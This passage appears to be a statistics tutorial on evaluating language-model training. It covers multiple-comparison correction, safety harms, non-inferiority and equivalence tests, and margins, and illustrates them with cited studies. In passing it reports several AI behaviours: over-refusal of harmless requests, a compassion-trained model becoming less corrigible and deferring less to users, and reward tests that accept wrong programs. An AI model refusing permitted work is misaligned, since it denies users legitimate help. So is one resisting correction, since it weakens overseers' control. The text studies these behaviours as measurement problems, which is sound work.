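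Jittham's first reason is sound if he chose the pooled test before seeing the results. The paper gives the average shift as 12.8 points, although its six per-model figures average 11.2. Either would be highly significant by the paper's test, but that test treats the 1,200 judgments per condition as independent even though they concern the same 200 reviews. Calling the other comparisons exploratory is also reasonable, but it should limit the conclusions drawn from them. The abstract states that more capable models show larger effects, yet in two of the three pairs from the same company, the reasoning model shifted less than the other model.

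Afrasyab's study combined the two approaches by naming one primary outcome, correcting thirteen subgroup tests with both Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg, and labelling the remaining analyses secondary or exploratory. The only subgroup without a significant result was cases with complete information (p = 0.16). That result would not have been significant without correction either, because Holm's method leaves the largest p-value unchanged when all the others are significant.

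### The case against correcting

Some researchers reject these corrections altogether. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman (1990) made the best-known case in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. He pointed out that a test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of a false positive no matter how many other tests a researcher runs. Correction reduces the number of false positives, but it also causes researchers to miss more real effects.

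He also objected that the correction, in his view, assumes chance explains everything until proven otherwise. Science presupposes that nature follows regular laws, he argued, so researchers should expect to find real associations. He thought they should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong, because otherwise they would overlook important findings.

Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replied to Rothman and to similar arguments by Thomas Perneger. Corrections such as Bonferroni limit false positives even if most of the effects are real, so they don't depend on assuming that every effect is zero. Without correction, two true null hypotheses are enough to raise the chance of at least one false positive to about twice the intended 5%. Leaving out the correction increases power, but so does any other loosening of the significance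 threshold, so the gain in power doesn't justify leaving out the correction in particular. Frane recommends a larger sample or, where that isn't feasible, waiting to make claims until a larger study has confirmed the trend.

Critics also call the choice of a family of tests arbitrary, because it could extend to every test in a researcher's career. Frane answers that choosing a family, like choosing a sample size, takes judgment but isn't arbitrary. He also doesn't accept that planning several tests in advance removes the need to correct for them. He warns that if researchers planned no tests, correcting for the ones they happened to run gives a false sense of security.

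Rothman is right about any one test that a reader picks without knowing its result. But a team that measures twelve outcomes and puts the best one in its abstract has chosen its claim after seeing the results, so the 5% false positive rate no longer applies to that claim. Correction matters less if the team publishes all twelve estimates with their intervals and doesn't single any out. Even then, on average 0.6 of the twelve 95% intervals will miss the true effect, so a reader who focuses on the most striking one can still be misled.

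### When the outcomes are possible harms

Rothman's concern about missed effects matters most when an outcome gets worse. Suppose training makes the model refuse 20% of harmless requests that it used to answer, and answer 5% that it used to refuse. The earlier power calculations apply here too, so a team testing 40 requests at the 0.0042 threshold would miss this harm about six times out of seven. The team could then truthfully report that no harm was significant after correction. A stricter correction would miss the harm more often, which would make the model look safer.

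EMEA therefore distinguishes between two uses of safety data. If a drug company wants to claim that its drug is safer in some respect, it has to treat that outcome like any other benefit. But when researchers run many tests to flag possible risks, EMEA calls correction for multiple testing "counterproductive for considerations of safety". It adds that a substantial difference in side effects can be a concern whatever its p-value, depending on how serious the side effects are.

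Whether the team should correct for multiple tests depends more on the direction of a change than on which outcome changed. If deception falls and the team wants to claim this as a benefit, it should correct for the other claims it could have made. A rise in deception is a warning that the team should take seriously at the uncorrected threshold or an even looser one. Raising the threshold to 10% increases the power to detect the harm described above from 47% to about 60%. If training changed nothing, the team would have an average of 0.6 false alarms across twelve independent outcomes. It can investigate each alarm with new prompts aimed at that outcome, which is much better than releasing a model with a problem it had the data to notice.

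When Cheung and Yang trained Qwen on general chat data, it gave harmful responses to 37.7% of prompts on the second measure with their method, compared with 32.1% with ordinary warmth training (p = 0.17). The paper's text nevertheless describes improvement on both measures in all four models. The difference may well be due to chance, but anyone planning to use the method on Qwen would have good reason to run more prompts first.

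The team could also group related outcomes, such as different forms of refusal, so that small increases in each count together. Drug statisticians sometimes do this with side effects, grouping them by organ system. Some failures are serious enough to investigate after a single occurrence. If the trained model gives usable instructions for a weapon on one prompt where the untrained model refused, the McNemar p-value is 1, but the team should still find out why before releasing the model.

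## When does a null result show that nothing was lost?

Safety training can cause a model to lose some ability or refuse harmless requests, so teams usually check for such losses and hope to find none. Suppose a team gives the same 40 general-knowledge questions to a model with and without safety training. The model without it answers 36 correctly (90%), and the safety-trained model answers 35 (87.5%). Three answers change from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, so the exact McNemar p-value is 1. The team reports that training had no significant effect on capability.

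The report is accurate but gives very little information. The Bonett–Price method gives a 90% interval from a gain of 8 points to a loss of 13, and a loss of 13 points would more than double the model's errors. Even if none of the 40 answers had changed, this interval would have reached a loss of 5.5 points, while the normal interval would have had zero width. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026), which tests a way of speeding up text generation, had two such cases and flagged them instead of counting them as passes.

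### Reversing the burden of proof

An ordinary significance test assumes no difference until the data show one, so a small enough study will nearly always fail to find one. To show that little was lost, the team has to assume instead that the loss is unacceptable, and try to reject that assumption. Before seeing the data, the team has to choose a margin, which is the largest loss it will accept.

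A *non-inferiority test* checks whether any loss from training is smaller than the margin. The team computes a 90% interval for the loss and declares non-inferiority if the upper end is below the margin. A 90% interval leaves 5% beyond each end, so this is a one-sided test at the 5% level. An *equivalence test* also checks whether any gain is smaller than the margin. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), declares equivalence if the whole 90% interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. Non-inferiority is enough for capability, where an improvement is not a concern, but a claim that training left some outcome unchanged needs equivalence.

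With a margin of 5 points, the interval can lead to several conclusions:

| 90% interval for the loss | Shows a loss? | Rules out a loss of 5 points? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 3 points | No | Yes | Any loss is acceptable |
| 1 to 4 points | Yes | Yes | There is a real but acceptable loss |
| −8 to 13 points | No | No | The test can't tell |
| 6 to 12 points | Yes | No | The loss is unacceptable |

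*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, gives an example of the second row. It found significant differences between the languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and the margin was 10. For results in the third row, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses the phrase "no difference detected", which doesn't suggest that the methods are alike. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) used 40 paired tasks and also had a margin of 10 points. Its two estimates of the difference were −10.00 and −9.58 points, practically on the margin, so the equivalence tests gave p-values of 0.50 and 0.47.

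### How many items it takes

Suppose both models would answer 90% of questions correctly in the long run, and each answers a separate set of n questions. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1/n). The upper bound falls below the margin if the estimated loss is at least 1.645 standard errors below it. If the true loss is zero, 80% of estimates are less than 0.842 standard errors above zero. For 80% power, the margin therefore has to equal 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors, which gives

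n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 446 questions per arm

With 40 questions per arm, the smallest loss that the team could expect to rule out with this power is 17 points.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that nothing was lost. If the true loss is 2 points, the test has to distinguish a loss of 2 points from a loss of 5, which takes about 1,340 questions per arm. If training improves accuracy by 2 points, about 210 are enough. Showing equivalence takes more questions because the interval can extend past the margin on either side. With 446 per arm, the power is 60%, and reaching 80% takes 617.

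Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed here too. The term 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 then becomes the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, which *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) calls churn. If churn is 10%, 248 independent questions are enough.

The number of questions a paired test needs depends on churn, not difficulty. Singh collected churn rates from 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions that take up less memory. Median churn was 14% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 4.8% on GPQA, a harder science test. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points takes 2,164 questions on MMLU and 749 on GPQA. But these figures use a z-value of 0.842, which suits a one-sided test, so they give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%. Reaching 80% takes about 3,000 questions on MMLU and 1,040 on GPQA.

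Churn can also be high when the average is unchanged. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these it got different questions right. A safety-trained model could likewise refuse as many harmless requests as before but now refuse medical questions it used to answer. The team should check which responses changed even when the total did not.

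### Choosing the margin

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance, so they had no standard of their own that a result could have failed to meet.

A team that chooses its equivalence margin after seeing the results can pick one wide enough to pass. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ways of routing text through the parts of a language model. With a margin of 0.02 in training loss, five of ten pairs of designs were equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten were. A team that set no margin beforehand can still report the smallest one its result would have passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and calls that margin an exclusion bound, because it rules out larger effects without establishing that smaller ones are unimportant.

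A good margin is justified by something outside the data. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the gap between its top models and the next group was 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. These margins are reasonable for comparing models, but they don't establish how large a loss users could tolerate.

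Other margins depend partly on the test's precision. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses half the effect of an established method or twice the standard error of the original model's score, whichever is larger. The second term prevents an unrealistically tight margin but also makes a noisier test easier to pass. For a model with 90% accuracy on 40 questions, that term would allow a loss of 9.5 points. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of the capability lost in preference training, chose 5 points partly because a model with no true change would pass. Its requirement that every task pass separately is strict. With three independent tasks and 80% power on each, a harmless intervention would pass all three only about half the time.

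For rare failures, a margin in percentage points can be far too wide. *EmoRSS* (2026) reduces needless refusals of emotional requests. In one model, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.52% to 2.08%, a fourfold increase that is still well within a 5-point margin. The paper sensibly states that its results "do not establish an absence of safety cost". A limit on the ratio of the two rates would suit rare failures better, though testing it takes many more prompts.

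The team that developed the training benefits from a wide margin, so whoever is responsible for deploying the model should set it, ideally after consulting the people who will use it. Whoever sets it needs to know how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose training lowers failures by 15 points on a kind of request that makes up one in 1,000, and raises needless refusals by 5 points on the rest. The model then refuses about 330 more harmless requests for every failure it avoids. That might be acceptable to prevent instructions for a weapon, but hardly to prevent rude remarks.

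The outcome measured must also be able to reveal the loss. *Beyond Creed* (2026) found that a safety-trained model scored almost as well as others on two sets of exam questions, and took this to rule out excessive refusal. But even a very cautious model has little reason to refuse an exam question. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) instead used 50 harmless requests, and acknowledged that these were too few to settle the question.

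Careless measurement makes non-inferiority easier to show, because a grader that makes the same errors in both arms shrinks any real difference. Evaluators can guard against this by including an arm that should fail, such as the original model with a system prompt that makes it overcautious. If the test doesn't detect the loss in that arm, a pass by the treated model is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

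### Two tests that could have failed

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write code by rewarding programs that passed a set of tests. One arm used the original tests, which accept some wrong programs, and the other used a much larger set of extra tests. Zhang wanted to know whether the weaker tests made the model worse at new tasks, and set a margin of 1.5 points before collecting any data, including pilot data. Each arm had five training runs, and every model attempted the same 292 new tasks.

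The arm with the weaker tests did 0.20 points worse, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Five other ways of calculating the bound also gave values below 1.5, and the result held in two more model families. Both arms had improved on the original model, so the small gap didn't come from two failed training runs.

The margin was still rather wide, since training had raised scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points and a loss of 1.5 could have cancelled most of that gain. The bound of 0.75 is more reassuring than the verdict. An average can also hide a loss concentrated in some of the tasks. On the 47 tasks whose original tests were known to accept wrong programs, the weaker tests lowered scores by 1.6 points (90% interval 0.4 to 2.8). Zhang labels this result exploratory, and it didn't replicate clearly in the other families.

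Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models to decide whether to keep an answer when another model argues against it. They set a margin of 5 points for accuracy lost under such a challenge. The trained model passed, with an interval from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.1. The original model lost between 13.5 and 28.8 points, which shows that the test could detect a loss.

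The non-inferiority result for overall accuracy did not reveal that training had made the model less likely to accept a correct challenge. When Qwen3-8B was wrong and its challenger was right, the original model ended on the correct answer 84.1% of the time and the trained model only 53.3%. Abbasloo and Cheng report this loss, and the gain from keeping correct answers outweighs it.

### Did training on animal compassion change anything else?

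Brazilek and Tidmarsh checked whether training on their documents about compassion for animals had side effects. They measured power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction), resistance to jailbreaks and performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, in models with and without this training. None of the differences was significant, and they took this as a sign that the training had "specifically targeted compassion representations". The last column below gives p-values recalculated on the assumption that the ± values are standard errors.

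| Outcome | Without animal documents | With animal documents | Published p-value | Recalculated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 0.334 ± 0.002 | 0.321 ± 0.002 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |
| Corrigibility | 0.365 ± 0.002 | 0.367 ± 0.002 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 2.05 ± 0.12 | 2.04 ± 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| HellaSwag | 0.77 ± 0.042 | 0.79 ± 0.042 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The ± values and p-values are consistent in the last two rows, although the paper labels the HellaSwag values as 95% intervals. They are inconsistent in the first two rows, and treating the ± values there as 95% intervals would make the mismatch worse. Either those ± values are too small or the p-values are too large.

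For power-seeking, the published p-value implies a 95% interval from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.2. If the ± values are correct instead, the fall is highly significant and the training did change this outcome. Either way, the data don't show that power-seeking stayed the same, but they do make a substantial increase unlikely, assuming that a higher score means more power-seeking.

For corrigibility, the published p-value implies an interval of roughly 3 points in either direction, but this is only a guess because the scores are so heavily rounded. The HellaSwag standard errors suggest about 100 questions, and the interval runs from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 14, so the result can't rule out a serious loss of ability. Each benchmark was run once per model, so the intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

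Other results in the same study are evidence that the effect was not limited to its target. Compassion towards humans also rose, and the model deferred less to users than the control trained on urban density did. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the data makes models less corrigible. To claim that an intervention affects only its target, a team would need to set a margin for each other outcome and show that the interval for the effect lies inside it.

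### When the safety-trained model ties with its control

A tie between the safety-trained model and its non-specific control needs the same treatment, so İşcan does not claim equivalence from the code-repair adapter's tie with its baseline. In the team's earlier near-tie, with 7 failures against 6, the interval of −14 to 19 points was too wide to establish either a difference or equivalence.

Here the margin should be the smallest specific effect that would make the safety examples worth using. Suppose this is 5 points. If the interval for the specific effect runs from −2 to 3 points, the team can conclude that the content adds too little to be worth using. If it runs from −2 to 12 points, the content may well be worthwhile, and the team needs more data.

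Narrowing the interval enough requires a large evaluation. If the two models' outcomes differ on 17% of prompts, ruling out a specific benefit of 5 points takes about 420 independent prompts, or about 925 if the prompts come in families of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each family. A claim about the training method would also require at least eight runs per arm, even if the prompts added no noise, given the earlier standard deviation of 4 points between runs.

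A study that falls short of this can still report which effect sizes it has ruled out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* estimates one content-specific effect at −0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.01. It states that the data exclude effects of 0.17 or more in either direction. A reader who cares about an effect of 0.10 can see that the study has not ruled it out.

Even a very precise tie between two trained models doesn't show where an improvement came from unless both clearly beat the untrained model. If neither does, the training may have failed in both arms, or the evaluation prompts may be unable to detect any change.
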